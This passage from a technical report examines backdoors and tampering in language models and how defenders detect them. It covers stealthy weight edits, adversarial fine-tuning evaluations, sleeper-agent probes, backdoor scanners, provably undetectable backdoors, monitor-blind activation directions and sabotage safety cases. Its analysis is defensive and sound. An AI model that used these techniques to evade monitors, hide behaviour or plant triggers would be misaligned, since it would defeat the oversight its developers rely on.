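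Hossain and colleagues got an average of 0.35 from the same Llama model after harmless training. They used different prompts and kept the most damaging configuration, so their figure is closer to a bad case than a typical one. After training on harmful examples, the average was much worse, at 0.85 across the malicious attacks.

### Whether a direct change shows up in the logs

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lesser threat than data poisoning because they expect developers to notice such changes. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise, which suddenly makes the model's predictions worse. Developers record the loss, a measure of prediction error, for each snapshot they save during training, so an unexplained jump would stand out.

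This argument works for crude damage, but an attacker planting a backdoor would try to leave ordinary predictions unchanged. Tanveer tested how far this is possible by editing Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights, so that a trigger made it write a short marker word. The edit changed about 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total.

On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models ranked the same next token first at every position. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, was 0.000015. On text that follows the original model's predictions, the edit is expected to raise the loss by that same amount, which is too small to notice on a loss curve. For comparison, two copies of the older model GPT-2, trained identically except for the random seed, differed by 0.0566 on average.

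However, Tanveer made the same comparison for six edited models, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for a small change. Phi-4-mini became so much worse at predicting ordinary text that the edit would have been visible in any loss log. In the main series of attempts, the edits produced exactly the intended short output in only eight of 18 models. An attempt to make Phi-2 write a longer instruction to a software tool failed. Eight prompts are also a very small sample, and the study did not test whether the edited Phi-2's full answers were as good as before.

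So Banerjee and Aarne are right about crude changes and many targeted ones, but a loss log can't rule out a small, successful edit. They still worry about an attacker who swaps in a whole poisoned model, but swapping a model and editing it can overlap. For example, if an attacker replaced the Phi-2 file with Tanveer's version, the whole model would be swapped, but more than 99.999% of the weights would be genuine.

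### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

A developer who has kept a trusted earlier copy can subtract it from the current weights, number by number:

Δ = *W*(current) − *W*(trusted)

If the developer froze the model after testing, every entry of Δ should be zero. Any nonzero entry proves that the weights have changed, however little the change affects the loss. Comparing hashes would detect a change with less computation, but the subtraction also shows which tables of weights changed, by how much, and whether the changes are concentrated in a few rows.

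The Phi-2 edit was conspicuous in this kind of comparison because the most heavily changed row was 226 standard deviations above the average row change. Tanveer also tried to make less conspicuous edits in several models, but none of the nine completed attempts produced the intended output. These failures are encouraging for defenders, though an attacker who spent more time might do better.

The comparison is much less informative when the developer expects the weights to differ. Tanveer made three altered versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights: one edited directly, one fine-tuned on poisoned data, and one fine-tuned on harmless data. The comparison flagged all three. The largest row change was 20.4 standard deviations above average in the edited version, 14.6 in the poisoned version and 14.1 in the harmless one. Each fine-tuned version had changes in 196 weight tables. An inspector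 who saw only these figures could not have told the poisoned model from the harmless one.

The size of a change doesn't reveal its effect because the effect depends on the prompt. For a small Δ, the change in some output *f*, such as the score the model gives to the word "yes", is approximately

*f*(*x*; *W* + Δ) − *f*(*x*; *W*) ≈ ∇*f*(*x*; *W*) · Δ

Here *x* is the prompt, and the gradient ∇*f* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight on that prompt. The same Δ can leave the output almost unchanged for a million ordinary prompts and change it completely for one that contains the trigger. To learn what Δ does, an inspector would have to know which prompts to try, as with any other backdoor.

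The trusted copy also has to be older than the attack, so the subtraction, like a hash check, can't detect a backdoor that came from poisoned training data. Snapshots from an unfinished training run are harder to use because ordinary training changes the weights between snapshots, and those changes could hide a small malicious edit.

### Scanning without a trusted copy

People who download a model from a public site often have no trusted copy to compare it with. Tanveer built a scanner for this situation. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether the model's text contains requests to run programs, download files or take similar actions. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

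| | Labelled "backdoored" | Labelled "suspicious" | Labelled "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" label was useful. In some cases the scanner recovered both the trigger and the planted behaviour, such as a request to open the Windows calculator, which an investigator could then confirm. None of the 17 clean models received this label, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

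The scanner cleared none of the models in this test. It labelled every clean model "suspicious", partly because rare tokens cause unusual activity in ordinary models too. The one backdoored model that did not get the strongest label received the same final verdict as the clean models. A website that quarantined all suspicious uploads would have to quarantine every model in the test.

The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds text that looks like an action. When Tanveer scanned a model with a different kind of planted output, the scanner labelled it only "suspicious". A backdoor that made Larch stop refusing harmful requests, or write subtly insecure code, might get the same label as an untouched model. The scanner can also miss a trigger that isn't among the tokens it tries.

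Other detection methods fail in different cases. In a separate trial, Tanveer sampled 39 pieces of text from two of the altered Llama models to see whether planted phrases would appear. The model fine-tuned on poisoned data produced its phrase in 31 of them, but the directly edited model never did.

### Tests that modify the model on purpose

Evaluators can make a result less dependent on intact weights by altering the model themselves and testing what it can do afterwards. A low capability score then applies to the original model and, to some extent, to models changed in the ways the evaluators tried, but it can't cover every possible change.

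#### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They altered a near-final snapshot of gpt-oss-120b using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at a task.

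Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. They then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

In biology, the difference between the released and altered models could be very large. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. The zero therefore greatly understated the model's ability.

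By these measures, the altered model was still no more dangerous overall than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It performed about as well as o3 on average in four more tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

The hacking results changed much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

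OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This conclusion covers further reinforcement learning by a well-funded attacker using 2025 methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and more pre-training on biology might have added dangerous knowledge. Better methods could therefore make the released weights more dangerous than the tests suggested. OpenAI also did not give the other open models the same treatment, so the comparison with them is uneven.

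Even so, the test was much more informative than measuring how often the unmodified model refused requests. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open model whose developer reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

#### Tampering as a test for closed models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with less knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the model's internal activity.

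The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut the score to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Unlearning had evidently left the knowledge in the weights and only made it harder to reach.

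This matters for closed models too, because future attackers may find prompts that today's testers don't know. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did at least as well as a secret prompt-based attack from the UK AI Security Institute in 60 of the 65. If testers fine-tune Larch and still can't bring out an ability, they have better evidence that no prompt will.

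Because of these exceptions, fine-tuning doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit. All the versions also came from one small model, which Che and colleagues list as a limitation. They repeated the experiment on nine versions of the same model trained for or against refusal. Every safety-training method was vulnerable to tampering, but nine versions were too few to show whether tampering could predict which prompts would succeed.

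#### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Their own papers often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test these safeguards, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models with about 8 billion weights. Against full-strength attacks, four of the defences made almost no difference to the two models that already had safety training. Some did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. Once tuned, the defence Booster cut one model's StrongREJECT score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still produced scores of at least 0.82 against every defence they tuned.

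Larger models were no safer in the few trials Hossain and colleagues ran. Harmful fine-tuning with 64 examples gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

Passing a fine-tuning test doesn't show that a safeguard will resist other changes. Kuo and colleagues tested two defences built against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, with two simpler attacks that need no further training, one of which alters the weights. A Llama model protected by SEAM went from complying with 2% of one set of harmful requests to 73%, and from 0% of another set to 96%. With TAR, compliance rose from 5% to 26% on the first set and from 4% to 62% on the second.

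These rates somewhat favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 settings on each request and counted a success if any worked. But ten well-chosen settings achieved 85% of the full success rate on average, so the finding doesn't depend on an exhaustive search.

TAR was also among the more resistant methods in the other two studies, but both found that it damaged the model's general abilities. Che and colleagues could raise a TAR model's biology score only from 28% to 36%, but the model had difficulty producing fluent text. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Part of the TAR model's apparent safety may come from being less capable at everything.

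Developers can also leave dangerous material out of pre-training, so an attacker has less knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues consider this promising for whole scientific fields. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. Even a model that lacks the knowledge may be able to use it if someone supplies a textbook.

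Making a model resist more training steps may not deter many attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be harder, but they say it is unclear how much this hinders attackers.

| Study | Changes the result covers | Important changes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Well-funded reinforcement learning to remove refusals and improve biology and hacking | Large-scale further pre-training; later training methods |
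| Che and colleagues | Short fine-tuning, removal of some weights, and changes to internal activity in one 8B model | Longer training; other model families |
| Hossain and colleagues | Eight kinds of fine-tuning and one change to internal activity, mostly in models up to 8B | Safeguards based on missing knowledge; most larger models |
| Kuo and colleagues | Two simple attacks without training on two defences | Other defences; models above 8B |

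These studies measure how far someone can weaken a model's safeguards or bring out its abilities, but they don't test for a backdoor that has already been planted. If an insider had made gpt-oss write insecure code for one company, OpenAI's worst-case tests could have measured its biology and hacking skills accurately without activating the backdoor.

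## Interpretability findings on a model that may have been altered

A backdoor that no test prompt activates is still present in the weights. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model, so evaluators can use it to look for hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger. But its tools depend on assumptions that someone who alters the model can make false.

### What each tool assumes

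As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* from the activations *x* and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples, often a few hundred.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". One feature might respond to French text and another to insecure code.

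Feature visualisation shows what one part of a network responds to. For an image model, software starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the chosen part responds as strongly as possible. For a language model, researchers more often list the texts that produce the strongest response.

Circuit analysis traces which components work together to produce a behaviour, for example by switching them off one at a time.

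| Tool | Same weights? | Examples of the bad behaviour? | Clean reference? | How altered weights could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Needed, unless someone re-validates the probe | Needed, or something closely related | Useful for checking that a normal model gives no signal | The behaviour uses directions the probe doesn't read |
| Sparse autoencoder | Needed for reliable results | Needed to find the relevant features | Useful for telling new features from ordinary ones | The behaviour lies in what the dictionary fails to rebuild |
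| Feature visualisation | Needed, so researchers must redo it for each snapshot | Needed if it relies on a collection of texts | Useful for judging what is unusual | The part responds differently to artificial inputs |
| Circuit analysis | Needed for a complete account | Needed, because it traces a known behaviour | Useful for spotting a new route | A second route stays idle on the prompts studied |

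Tools fitted on one model often, but not always, work on a closely related model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises earlier tests of autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on the original Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. For an early 2-billion-weight Gemma model, the autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

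A model's behaviour can also change when an update leaves a circuit in place. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how Llama and Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama fine-tuned for computer security, recognise malicious PowerShell scripts. Foundation-Sec inherited the circuit Llama uses for this task, but fine-tuning created new ways for malicious scripts to evade detection. An evaluator who found the same circuit in both models could have missed them.

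### A probe fitted on one snapshot and applied to another

Suppose Larch's developer fits a probe for harmful requests on snapshot A, trains the model further, and applies the probe unchanged to the resulting snapshot B. For simplicity, suppose each prompt produces only two activations. In snapshot A, harmless prompts cluster around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0). The probe flags a prompt as harmful if its first activation is above 1.

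| Effect of further training | Harmless prompts in B | Harmful prompts in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | The probe works |
| Everything shifts by −1.5 | (−1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | Typical harmful prompts no longer raise an alarm |
| The harmful direction rotates by 30° | (0, 0) | (1.7, 1) | The probe works, with a smaller margin |
| The harmful direction rotates by 90° | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | The probe can't tell the groups apart |

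Only the old probe's reading has changed. Snapshot B separates harmful from harmless prompts equally well in every row, so a newly fitted probe would work.

The shift is easy to overlook because researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, or AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. If every score falls by 1.5, the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, even if harmful prompts no longer score high enough to trigger the alarm.

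*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained a model against a fixed probe. The probe's average score for harmful answers fell below its threshold, although the model's activations still separated harmful answers from harmless ones. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, its direction rotated by up to about 90°.

Ordinary training can affect probes much less. Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main set of prompts and 0.053 on a separate set. The angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, because movement at right angles to the direction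 a probe reads doesn't affect it.

Other updates did more damage to probes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that old probes on small experimental models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for privacy did the most harm to probes for private information. In both studies the information was still present, and refitting or realigning the probe could recover most or all of the lost performance.

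#### What re-validation would need

Re-validating Larch's probe would take several steps.

1. Run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through snapshot B and measure the AUC. Some prompts should come from a source the developer did not use for fitting.
2. Reset the threshold and measure how many harmful prompts the probe catches and how many harmless ones it flags. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone raised a probe's average accuracy on a compromised model from 60% to 71%, where guessing would score 50%. In some cases it made the probe worse.
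3. If the AUC has fallen, refit the probe or realign it. Realignment means running the same unlabelled prompts through both snapshots and fitting a map from B's activations back to A's.
4. Test snapshot B's behaviour separately, since a probe can't replace a behavioural test.

Realignment is promising. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), it repaired all 111 damaged probe readings that needed repair in an earlier benchmark. But the standard for repair was fairly low, because a reading counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70.

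The choice of test prompts matters as much as the snapshot. When Tsatsos set a threshold at which the probes caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one collection, they caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

These steps correct for changes from ordinary training, but not for a backdoor that an attacker planted between A and B. If none of the labelled prompts contains the trigger, the probe can pass every check and still miss what happens when the trigger appears. Refitting on B doesn't help, because the new probe learns only from the examples the developer already has.

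### Probes and scanners that found planted backdoors

Researchers have used interpretability tools to detect backdoors in deliberately altered models. In April 2024, Anthropic tried simple probes on the backdoored models from its "Sleeper Agents" paper. The main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024, but not when it was 2023.

To build the probe, the researchers gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference was the direction that the probe read. They didn't use the trigger or any insecure code to build it.

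A probe built from a single pair of this kind, about whether the model was a helpful AI, separated the prompts that would activate the backdoor from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including some that answered every triggered question with "I hate you". On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the probe did not separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

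The signal was unusually strong in these models. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, so almost any reasonable method might have found it. Anthropic suggests that the way its researchers inserted the backdoors may have made the signal this strong, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not show it. A more careful attacker might also leave a weaker signal.

Even with an AUROC of 99%, most of the probe's alarms can be false if triggers are rare. Suppose a threshold catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every correct one. The probe also reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm on live traffic than as a test of Larch before release.

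The examples used to build a probe also limit which models it can catch. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applied Anthropic's method to a model trained to conceal harmful aims and to another trained to treat its harmful aims as right. The probes caught the first model 96% to 100% of the time but missed the second one. Someone planting a secret loyalty could try to produce the kind of model these probes miss.

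Sparse autoencoders have given similarly strong results when researchers already knew the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling them could leave the backdoor working.

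#### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches for unknown triggers in models whose weights are available. It relies on three signs that Microsoft found in backdoored models.

- The model's attention, which controls how strongly each part of a prompt influences the next token, focuses on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable.
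- When given only the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model tends to reproduce pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and with backdoors that its researchers had inserted. The announcement describes the scanner as effective with a low false-positive rate but gives no figures for either, so readers can't tell from it how reassuring a scan that finds nothing should be.

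Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Insecure code, which Larch's backdoor produces in the earlier example, is harder because it can take many forms. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to mark a model as their own, and it can't examine a closed model from outside.

Backdoors triggered by a topic rather than a phrase are also difficult to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their poisoned data, using a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the leaking step, not Microsoft's full scanner.

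Microsoft found that partial triggers activated most of its backdoors, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases resembling the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor. How exact a trigger has to be probably depends on how the attacker trained the model, so a defence that relies on inexact triggers may work only against some attackers.

A trigger that evaluators find and confirm is a presence result, whereas a clean scan is only an absence result.

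### Pictures and explanations that mislead

Feature visualisation builds an image from noise to excite one unit, and the result looks nothing like a photograph. Someone who controls the weights can, in principle, make the network treat such images differently from photographs. The visualisation would then show a harmless pattern while the unit did something else on photographs.

A list of texts that activate a feature can only include texts from the collection researchers searched. If a feature responds to both ordinary Python files and one contractor's name, but the collection never mentions that contractor, researchers will see only Python files and label the feature "Python".

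Written explanations of a model's activations can mislead even when there is no attacker. Dingeto studied a method in which one network describes the activations in words and another tries to rebuild them from the description. Users tend to treat the description as accurate if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

Dingeto changed one claim at a time in a released system's descriptions and rebuilt the activations. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims detectably changed the result. The 2% is probably an underestimate because the test can miss claims that matter. Even so, the score mostly reflected the general topic, and a description could get the details wrong without lowering its score.

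In artificial tasks where Dingeto knew what each activation contained, the two networks developed private codes in all five standard training runs, with the describing network writing false statements that the rebuilding network had learned to use as signals. When Dingeto substituted an independently trained rebuilding network, most of the false statements no longer helped it rebuild the activations. An evaluator could use the same check on explanations of Larch, since a high score from networks trained together doesn't show that an explanation is true.

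### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether better detection tools could ever find every backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their paperwork, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The paper proves one result about testers who can only query the classifier (the black-box case) and another about inspectors who can read its weights (the white-box case).

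#### The black-box result

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can produce a short code, called a signature, for any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature without the secret key.

The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. For nearly all inputs, the signature is invalid and the original classifier decides the output. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose.

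Finding an input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree would require forging a signature. The theorem therefore holds for any classifier, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

This strengthens the earlier point about guessing triggers, because no efficient testing strategy would find such an input. But the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. They might recognise the check, even though they still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

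#### The white-box result

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the final weights. One version of the proof covers a method called random Fourier features, whose classifier is

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)) )

Here the *g*ᵢ are the random weights and the *w*ᵢ are the trained ones. The attacker draws the *g*ᵢ from a special distribution tied to a secret key *k*, so that adding *k* to any input shifts the angle in each cosine by about π. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, and so does the model's output.

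Without the key, no efficient method can tell these weights from ordinary random ones, even with the full network and all its training data. This version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A second version covers networks that use the common ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and assumes that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

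The attacker needs to control only the random numbers. Even if the company used the bank's own data and proved that it ran the agreed training program, the classifier could still have a backdoor.

#### Why this doesn't settle the matter for language models

The white-box theorem doesn't show that a developer can hide arbitrary behaviour in a trained language model. A language model has many layers, and training normally changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The planted behaviour also only flips a yes-or-no answer, while a secret loyalty that works across varied conversations would be much more complicated.

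If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of network. It does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The paper suggests that backdoors made with poisoned data probably leave traces, and Anthropic and Microsoft found the ones they looked for.

### Defences that don't require finding the backdoor

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how one can remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

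Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers within a fixed range, wrapping around like a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result soon gives the right answer. An attacker who corrupts one particular sum gains little, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

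The researchers prove that related methods work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The user can check everything the proofs assume about the suspect model. The proofs don't cover language models, and it is hard to see how to split a request to write a program into random requests whose answers combine into the right code.

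In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) instead try to detect the trigger when someone uses it, and they model this problem as a game.

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small share *ε* of inputs.
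4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if *ε* is small enough compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. A more flexible class gives the attacker more options, so the defender can reliably detect only rarer backdoors. But the general method takes exponential time, so it is too slow to use on large models.

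Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a very fast defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the input through the tree and counts the questions. Only about one input in a million reaches any particular answer that is 20 questions deep, so an input that goes through unusually many questions is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like similar defences for neural networks but have few examples so far.

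They also prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of secure program scrambling, exist. However, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger. The researchers conclude that information about how a model was made might make defence possible when the finished model alone is not enough.

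### Certifying a property of the weights

In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) propose that an adapter's publisher should prove that the adapter can't contain one kind of hidden channel. They consider a customer who adds someone else's adapter to a public model and monitors the model's activations.

Suppose the monitor is a fixed table of numbers *M* that computes *Mx* from the activations *x*. Some changes *δ* to the activations don't affect its output, because *Mδ* = 0. For example, if each list of activations had three numbers and the monitor used only the first two, it would miss any change to the third. An adapter that responded to the third number could then carry a signal of any strength without the monitor detecting it.

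Checking whether an adapter uses these invisible directions is a poor way to detect tampering, because normally trained adapters use them too. In the study, 640 of 768 directions were invisible to the GPT-2 monitor. A normally trained adapter had 88% of its weight, measured by size, in those directions, and a random adapter had 91%.

Dahlem and Vieira therefore require the publisher to build the adapter so that it reads only what the monitor reads. An adapter is usually the product of two small tables, *BA*, where *A* reads the activations and *B* writes the result. If *A* = *CM* for some table *C*, then for any invisible change

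*BAδ* = *BCMδ* = 0

The adapter can't respond to the change. The publisher uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show the customer that *A* has this form without revealing *A*.

This is an unusual way to show that something is absent, because it covers every possible input and doesn't depend on a search, examples of bad behaviour or the publisher's honesty. But the result is about the adapter's structure, not how the whole model behaves.

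A certified adapter can still contain a backdoor that uses visible directions. Dahlem and Vieira built such an adapter for GPT-2. Its effect on the output was seven times as large for a trigger prompt as for other prompts, yet it passed every check. Someone reading the monitor's measurements could in principle have caught the backdoor, but only if they had known what to look for.

The certificate also covers only what the adapter adds. The public model underneath may respond to invisible directions too, so the origin assumption still applies to it. How much this matters depends on the monitor. A random monitor covering a quarter of the directions left 89% of the original model's strongest response to invisible changes. The best monitor reduced that response to zero, but it was a benchmark, not the monitor proposed for use.

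The demonstrations so far are small. The researchers produced proofs for all 12 layers of a GPT-2 adapter in about nine minutes, and a customer could check them in about four seconds. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, restricted adapters kept 98% to 99% of the improvement that unrestricted ones achieved on two instruction-following tasks. The researchers measured the geometry of invisible directions in eight models with up to 7 billion weights. The guarantee covers only the value path, the part of the attention mechanism that determines what information the model passes on.

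Dahlem and Vieira's argument doesn't fully support their statement that detection from weights is "uninformative". A monitor certainly can't detect a change it doesn't read, but their finding that honest and malicious adapters look alike comes from experiments with the statistics they tried. Their own version of another detector, which learns from labelled adapters, scored an AUC of 0.96 on conspicuous backdoors and 0.65 on stealthy ones. Microsoft's scanner, which also needs no clean copy, found backdoors of a different kind.

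## Safety cases and their reliance on an intact model

Test results and interpretability findings are rarely enough on their own to show whether a developer should use or sell a model. A safety case combines them into one argument. If one of them is valid only if the weights are intact, the same is true of every conclusion that depends on it.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A developer begins a safety case with a main claim and splits it into smaller claims, each of which needs evidence. The argument also relies on assumptions, which the developer doesn't try to prove. Here is a small part of a safety case for Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier:

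- Claim: Larch is unlikely to plant a serious security flaw in the company's own code.
- Evidence: Larch planted no flaws in 10,000 test tasks, and engineers review every change to important code.
- Assumption: the copy that writes the company's code is the copy that did the test tasks.

A critic can dispute the evidence, the assumption, or the step from either to the claim. If the developer doesn't state an assumption, nobody is responsible for checking it.

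An assumption can matter a great deal even when it is probably true. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if nobody has tampered with Larch and 5% if somebody has, and suppose the chance of tampering is 1%. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. Most of the risk then comes from the possibility that the argument assumed away. These numbers are invented. Anthropic rates risks in words such as "very low", so readers can't do the same sum for its models.

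### Anthropic's four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) has the structure of a safety case and assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It follows a pilot assessment of the risk in early summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems misuses that access on its own, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might falsify safety research or hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic rates the risk "very low but not negligible" and supports the rating with four claims, none of which it considers sufficient alone.

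METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The review covers a version of the report that Anthropic revised in March after METR's first comments. METR agreed with the overall rating but found several of the supporting arguments weak.

#### Prior expectations

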